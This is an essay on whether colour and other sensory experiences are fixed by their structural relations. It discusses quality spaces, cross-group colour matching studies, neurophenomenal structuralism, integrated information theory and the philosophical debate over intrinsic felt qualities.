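So asymmetry can reveal a swap within one set of qualities, but not that another person's colour experiences have none of the qualities mine have. However asymmetric my colours are, a function f could pair each of them with one of hers so that d′(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y) for every pair, just as three railway stations can form the same asymmetric chain as Ada, Ben and Cleo. Palmer called the general limit an "isomorphism constraint": behaviour can reveal the structure of someone's colour experience but not which experiences have that structure.

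It is unclear whether such foreign qualities are possible. Birds are probably not an example of the same structure with different qualities. Many have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, and they may well see colours that no human can imagine, but those colours presumably form a different structure.

### Drawing a map from judgments

All of this assumes that we know how the colours are arranged. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) explains that psychologists find this out by asking people to compare colours. A participant looks at a blue patch and reports whether purple or orange is more like it. A program then uses many such reports to place the colours as points in a quality space, with similar colours close together.

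The judgments also determine how many dimensions the space needs. Suppose people rate the difference between neighbouring colours (red-yellow, yellow-green, green-blue and blue-red) as 1, and the difference between opposite colours (red-green and yellow-blue) as about 1.4. These colours can't lie on a line. If yellow is 1 away from red and green is 1 away from yellow, then green is either 2 away from red or in the same place as red, and neither matches the rating of 1.4. The four colours do fit in a plane, where they form the corners of a square.

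Real hues also form a closed loop, although wavelengths of light form a line. Violet and red look alike even though they are at opposite ends of the spectrum. *Neurocentrist identity theory and neuro-phenomenal typing* argues more broadly that, in several of the senses, differences between experiences seem to follow the brain's responses rather than the physical make-up of the stimuli.

Psychologists have arranged the experiences of other senses in other shapes, with musical pitch as a helix and tastes as a tetrahedron. In 1916 Hans Henning arranged smells as a prism with six primary odours at its corners. He had picked the six with two collaborators on a walk through a botanical garden, and later researchers criticized him for assuming what he should have tested. Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions smell has.

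The philosopher Austen Clark argued in 1993 that we can identify a sensory quality by its place in such an order. David Rosenthal builds the space from the smallest differences a creature can detect, so that it also covers perceptions the creature isn't conscious of. His method can therefore be used with animals. Since unconscious states can also have a place in the space, having one can't be what makes a state conscious.

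### Do other people's colours match?

If the similarities among colours are asymmetric enough, we can compare two people's colour experiences without assuming that their reds correspond. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) compared groups of people this way. They used Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which relies only on the distances between colours within each group. They collected judgments of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, most of whom probably had trouble telling red from green. No participant judged more than 162 of the 4,371 pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

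| Groups compared | Correlation of distances (one example) | Correct partner | Correct partner among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | | 1.1% | 5.4% |

A score of 51% is better than it sounds, because many of the 93 colours are nearly the same and confusing two similar turquoises is a minor error. Matching failed for the mixed groups even though the correlation was fairly high, probably because reds and greens lie close together in the atypical groups' space but far apart in the typical groups' space. The remaining mismatch was also consistently larger for the mixed groups than within either kind of group, so the failure was not just due to a poor search.

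The method could have revealed some inversions. If red things looked to one group the way green things look to another, with the other colours rearranged to suit, the best match in an asymmetrical space would pair the first group's red with the second group's green. Typical groups matched red with red, which is evidence against such a swap between groups. But averaging would have hidden a few inverted people, and the University of Tokyo describes comparisons between individuals as future work. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports a related comparison in which the arrangement of colours was consistent between young children and adults.

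None of these results is evidence for or against foreign qualities, because a person who had them would give exactly the same judgments. Kawakita and colleagues accept this. They treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, and they point out that a language model's colour judgments also match people's. Allen uses the same fact to argue against the claim that a shared structure shows a shared experience.

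### Neurophenomenal structuralism

We could deny that foreign qualities are possible at all. In Lyre's version, neurophenomenal structuralism consists of two assumptions:

1. The place of an experience in the structure of experiences completely determines which experience it is.
2. The structure of neural states mirrors the structure of experiences.

On the first assumption, if two people's colour experiences have the same structure, they are the same experiences, and their qualities cannot differ in any further way. Lyre defines "mirrors" precisely, using a homomorphism from neural states to experiences in which every experience corresponds to at least one neural state. Several neural states may map to the same experience, so two slightly different patterns of firing can correspond to the same sensation of red.

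Lyre had introduced these ideas in a more cautious 2021 paper with Sascha Fink and Lukas Kob. They proposed that *scientists* should identify experiences by their relations to one another, and said only that they were sympathetic to the stronger view that experiences have no intrinsic qualities. A researcher can follow their method and still believe in such qualities.

The best-known evidence concerns the second assumption. In 2009 Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger scanned the brains of people looking at colours, and treated each visual area's response to a colour as a point in a space with many dimensions. In area V4, the points for different hues formed a loop like the one people's judgments produce. The match was closer there than in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, although V1's activity also differed from colour to colour. An area's responses can therefore carry information about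 colours without being arranged the way people's judgments are.

Different people's brains also seem to respond to colours in similar ways. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes how Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded brain activity while 15 people saw reds, greens and yellows, and used patterns shared across people to predict which colour a person was looking at. Bartels does not think this shows how red feels to anyone. Someone who believes in intrinsic qualities can accept both findings, since she has no reason to deny that qualities depend on the brain in an orderly way.

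### Which neural patterns could do the job?

Many things in a brain have structure, and some of that structure will resemble a quality space by accident. To narrow the candidates, Paßler and Doerig note that scientists know the structure of other people's experiences only from what those people report or do. If neural structure mirrors experience, and reports reflect experience, then the same neural structure must shape the reports in a way that preserves the relations. They derive four criteria from this requirement.

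*Sensitivity* requires that a change in the structure affects later processing. The positions of neurons in the tissue don't meet this requirement, as Facchin argued about the body map in the touch area. *Organisation* requires the effects to be systematic, so that similar states have similar contents, as in the bees' dance but not in the monkeys' alarm calls.

*Exploitation*, which Paßler and Doerig take from Shea's work on exploitable correspondence, requires the brain to use the relations. Suppose cells in V4 respond to red, orange and blue with overlapping patterns, and the patterns for red and orange overlap most. The next area might use a "winner-take-all" read-out, which keeps the strongest signal and silences the rest. Its three states would then be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each pair is √2 apart, so red would be as different from orange as from blue. Researchers have proposed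 such a read-out for colour, so V4 could match the quality space perfectly without being the source of people's judgments.

But people judge red to be more like orange than like blue, so some pathway must preserve that relation. If experimenters could distort the pattern in V4 without destroying it, and people's similarity judgments shifted to match, that would be good evidence that the pathway runs through V4.

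The last criterion is *contextualisation*. Suppose a plane of neural activity has two axes, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow. Another part of the brain has an identical plane for emotion, with axes from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. Nothing inside either plane distinguishes it from the other. If we exchanged their connections to the rest of the brain, the colour plane would function as the emotion plane. Paßler and Doerig conclude that no local patch of cortex fixes the content of an experience by itself.

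They are right about the patch, but a structuralist can treat the connections as more structure, as Carnap added roads and telephone lines to his railway map. The same problem then arises for the whole brain, whose outermost connections lead to eyes and muscles. Either those links to the world help to fix what an experience is like, or the brain's total structure has to be distinctive enough to fix it without them.

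Mason (2012), in *Consciousness and the structuring property of typical data*, tries to show how a brain might supply its own context. Suppose four neurons, a, b, c and d, have three typical states: only a is active, only a and c are active, or all but b are active. In the order a, c, d, b, the active neurons always sit together at one end. Only this order and its reverse have that property, so the typical states determine a relation among the neurons without anyone choosing it from outside. This is a useful answer to Newman's complaint that relations are too easy to find. But a mathematician can extract this order whether or not the brain uses it, so by the exploitation criterion it isn't yet a candidate.

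### An experience as a pattern of causes and effects

Integrated information theory, or IIT, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, rejects the idea that reports should decide which structure matters. Its defenders begin with features that they think every experience has, such as being unified and being one specific experience rather than another, and ask what a physical system would need in order to have them. Roughly, the method is as follows:

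1. Take a set of units, such as neurons, in their current state.
2. For each group of units, work out which earlier and later states of the system its current state makes more likely.
3. Divide the system in every possible way, and keep only the causes and effects that the separate parts could not account for.
4. Record how the remaining causes and effects overlap.

The result is a cause-effect structure, and IIT identifies an experience with the structure of whichever set of units is most integrated in this sense. Every feature of the experience is supposed to correspond to a feature of the structure, so the structure leaves out no quality of the experience. Newman's objection has less force here because the relations are causal.

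*Of maps and grids* illustrates the difference from ordinary neuroscience with two small model networks that turn an eye towards a bright dot. Neighbouring units affect one another in the grid but not in the map. Both networks do the task equally well, but according to IIT only the grid has a structure that could account for the way visual space feels extended.

IIT also implies that neurons that are not firing may affect experience. Suppose neuron B is silent but healthy, and its firing would make neuron C fire. B's silence is then one of the reasons for C's silence. If we block B so that it can never fire, brain activity stays the same, but the cause-effect structure changes, and so the experience may change too. Paßler and Doerig object that the person's reports would not change, because nothing that produces them has changed. Removing unused connections, or adding loops with no downstream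 effects, creates the same difficulty.

Defenders of IIT accept the consequence. They distinguish a silent neuron, which could still fire, from a disabled one, and they count the effect on experience as a prediction of the theory. Tsuchiya, who worked on the colour matching, and his colleagues defended theories of this type in 2019. They argued that each of us knows from our own case that experiences and reports are linked, and that this link justifies collecting reports and building theories on them. In their view, we can then use a theory that succeeds where reports are reliable to study cases where they are not.

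The reply is reasonable in principle, because scientists do extend theories beyond the cases that supported them. But a person with blocked neurons could still report her experience. She would tell us sincerely that nothing had changed, and IIT would require us to say that she was wrong. Kleiner (2024), in *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science*, gives a general proof of the underlying problem. If the experience a theory predicts can vary independently of the experience that scientists infer from behaviour, then any theory that is even slightly informative can always be falsified. The best-known case is the "unfolding argument", in which someone replaces a network that has loops with a larger network without loops that gives all the same answers. According to IIT, the replacement has no experience.

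### Which relations belong to experience?

Structuralists need to show that experiences are fixed by their relations to one another, not just that they *can* be arranged in a structure. Tsuchiya and Hayato Saigo tried to show this in 2021 with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects only by the arrows between them. They used the Yoneda lemma, by which all the arrows into an object determine that object up to isomorphism.

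Regions of the visual field give a simple example, and *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes research that models visual space with such regions. An arrow goes from X to A if region X lies inside region A. If exactly the same regions lie inside A and inside B, then A and B are the same region, because every region lies inside itself, so A must lie inside B and B inside A. Tsuchiya and Saigo suggest that we can characterize an experience in the same way, by its relations to all others, without having to define it from within.

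The lemma is true, but to use it to compare A with B, we already have to know which region each X is. It shows that two items in one category can't differ if they are related in the same way to every identified item. It doesn't apply to comparisons between my category and yours, and two categories can have the same arrows and entirely different objects, so the argument doesn't rule out foreign qualities.

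Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, ask the prior question of when a mathematical structure belongs to experience. They show that two conditions many researchers seem to treat as sufficient are far too easy to meet: the structure's items stand for aspects of experience, such as colours, and its axioms hold. A topology, for example, is a list of subsets that satisfies a few axioms. We can give any set of colours a topology that lists every subset, and another that lists only four. Both would count as the structure of colour experience even though they are incompatible, and we wouldn't have to know anything about colour to say so. We could also redefine the distances between colours however we liked.

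They propose a stricter test based on variations, which are changes from one experience to another. A structure belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience changes exactly when a variation breaks the structure.

Suppose I see a reference chip with two others below it, and the left one looks less like the reference than the right one (b₁ < b₂). If someone swaps the two chips, the relation no longer holds from left to right, and I no longer experience the left one as less similar. If someone changes both colours but leaves the left one less similar, the relation and the experience both remain. Relative similarity therefore passes the test, provided that people judge it consistently.

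Kleiner and Ludwig argue that distances measured in real numbers fail because mathematicians construct a real number from infinite sequences of fractions, and nothing in experience corresponds to that. This argument seems too quick, since there are several ways to construct the real numbers, and a mathematician who follows Russell would say that only the structure these constructions share matters. But it seems doubtful that one shade differs from another by an infinitely precise amount, so many published quality spaces may have more structure than the experiences they describe.

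The test works because it requires a relation that someone experiences. This is close to what Carnap meant by a founded relation, and it has the same drawback, because "looks less similar than" is not a logical term and we have to know what looking similar is like to understand it.

### Does a felt quality remain?

Hues and musical notes are a hard case for structuralists. Twelve evenly spaced notes in an octave form a ring, if we treat notes an octave apart as the same, and so do twelve evenly spaced hues. The rings have the same structure, but hearing a middle C is nothing like seeing green, so the difference may seem to lie in the intrinsic quality of the experiences.

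A structuralist will answer that the rings match only because we have ignored the rest of the structure around them, such as the loudness of notes and the lightness of colours. Kawakita and colleagues expect that people would generally judge a note to be more similar to other sounds than to any colour, and they hold that including more relations lets us characterize an experience more uniquely. This answer is good but incomplete.

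Those who believe in felt qualities can extend their case in reply. They can imagine a mind that has all the same relations among colours, sounds, pains, moods and memories as mine, but in which every quality is foreign to me. No relation could distinguish the two minds. Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary adds support. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. Because the relations among colours are asymmetrical, she even knows which point on the colour map is red. Most people still feel that she learns something when she first sees a tomato.

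Structuralists can reply that Mary previously had only a description of the state and is now in it. Someone who has memorized a map of Venice still hasn't been there, and we don't explain this by saying that the map omits a hidden ingredient of the city. As for the foreign mind, suppose someone replaced all the qualities of my experiences with foreign ones overnight, including those in my memories. I would wake up, look at a tomato and notice no change. The supposed difference wouldn't affect any of my judgments, preferences or thoughts. In that respect, it resembles Lewis's swap of the properties behind mass and charge.

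The comparison with Lewis is weaker than it seems, because nearly everyone claims to be acquainted with how red looks, whereas nobody claims this of the property that underlies mass. Russellian monists rely on this contrast. But the look of red, like the feel of velvet, may seem simple and self-contained without being so.

A better test is a creature whose only experience, throughout its life, is of one unchanging expanse of red. This experience has no others to be related to, so if the creature could still be seeing red and not blue, experiences aren't fixed by their relations to one another. Lyre holds that sensory systems transmit only changes, which suggests that the creature would detect nothing. People who look into an even field of coloured light do report that the colour fades within minutes. But this may show only that visual cells adapt, and a defender of intrinsic qualities can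 imagine a creature whose cells don't.

Structuralists also have to say which relation orders the experiences. If any relation will do, Newman's argument applies. If they mean the felt similarity between colours, they have removed the felt quality from each colour but kept it in the relation. Lyre chooses relations in space and time, which he thinks the brain's activity shares with the outside world. Those relations are not felt, so they don't reintroduce the felt quality. But they also hold among many neural states that nobody experiences, and his programme is not meant to explain why only some neural states are conscious.
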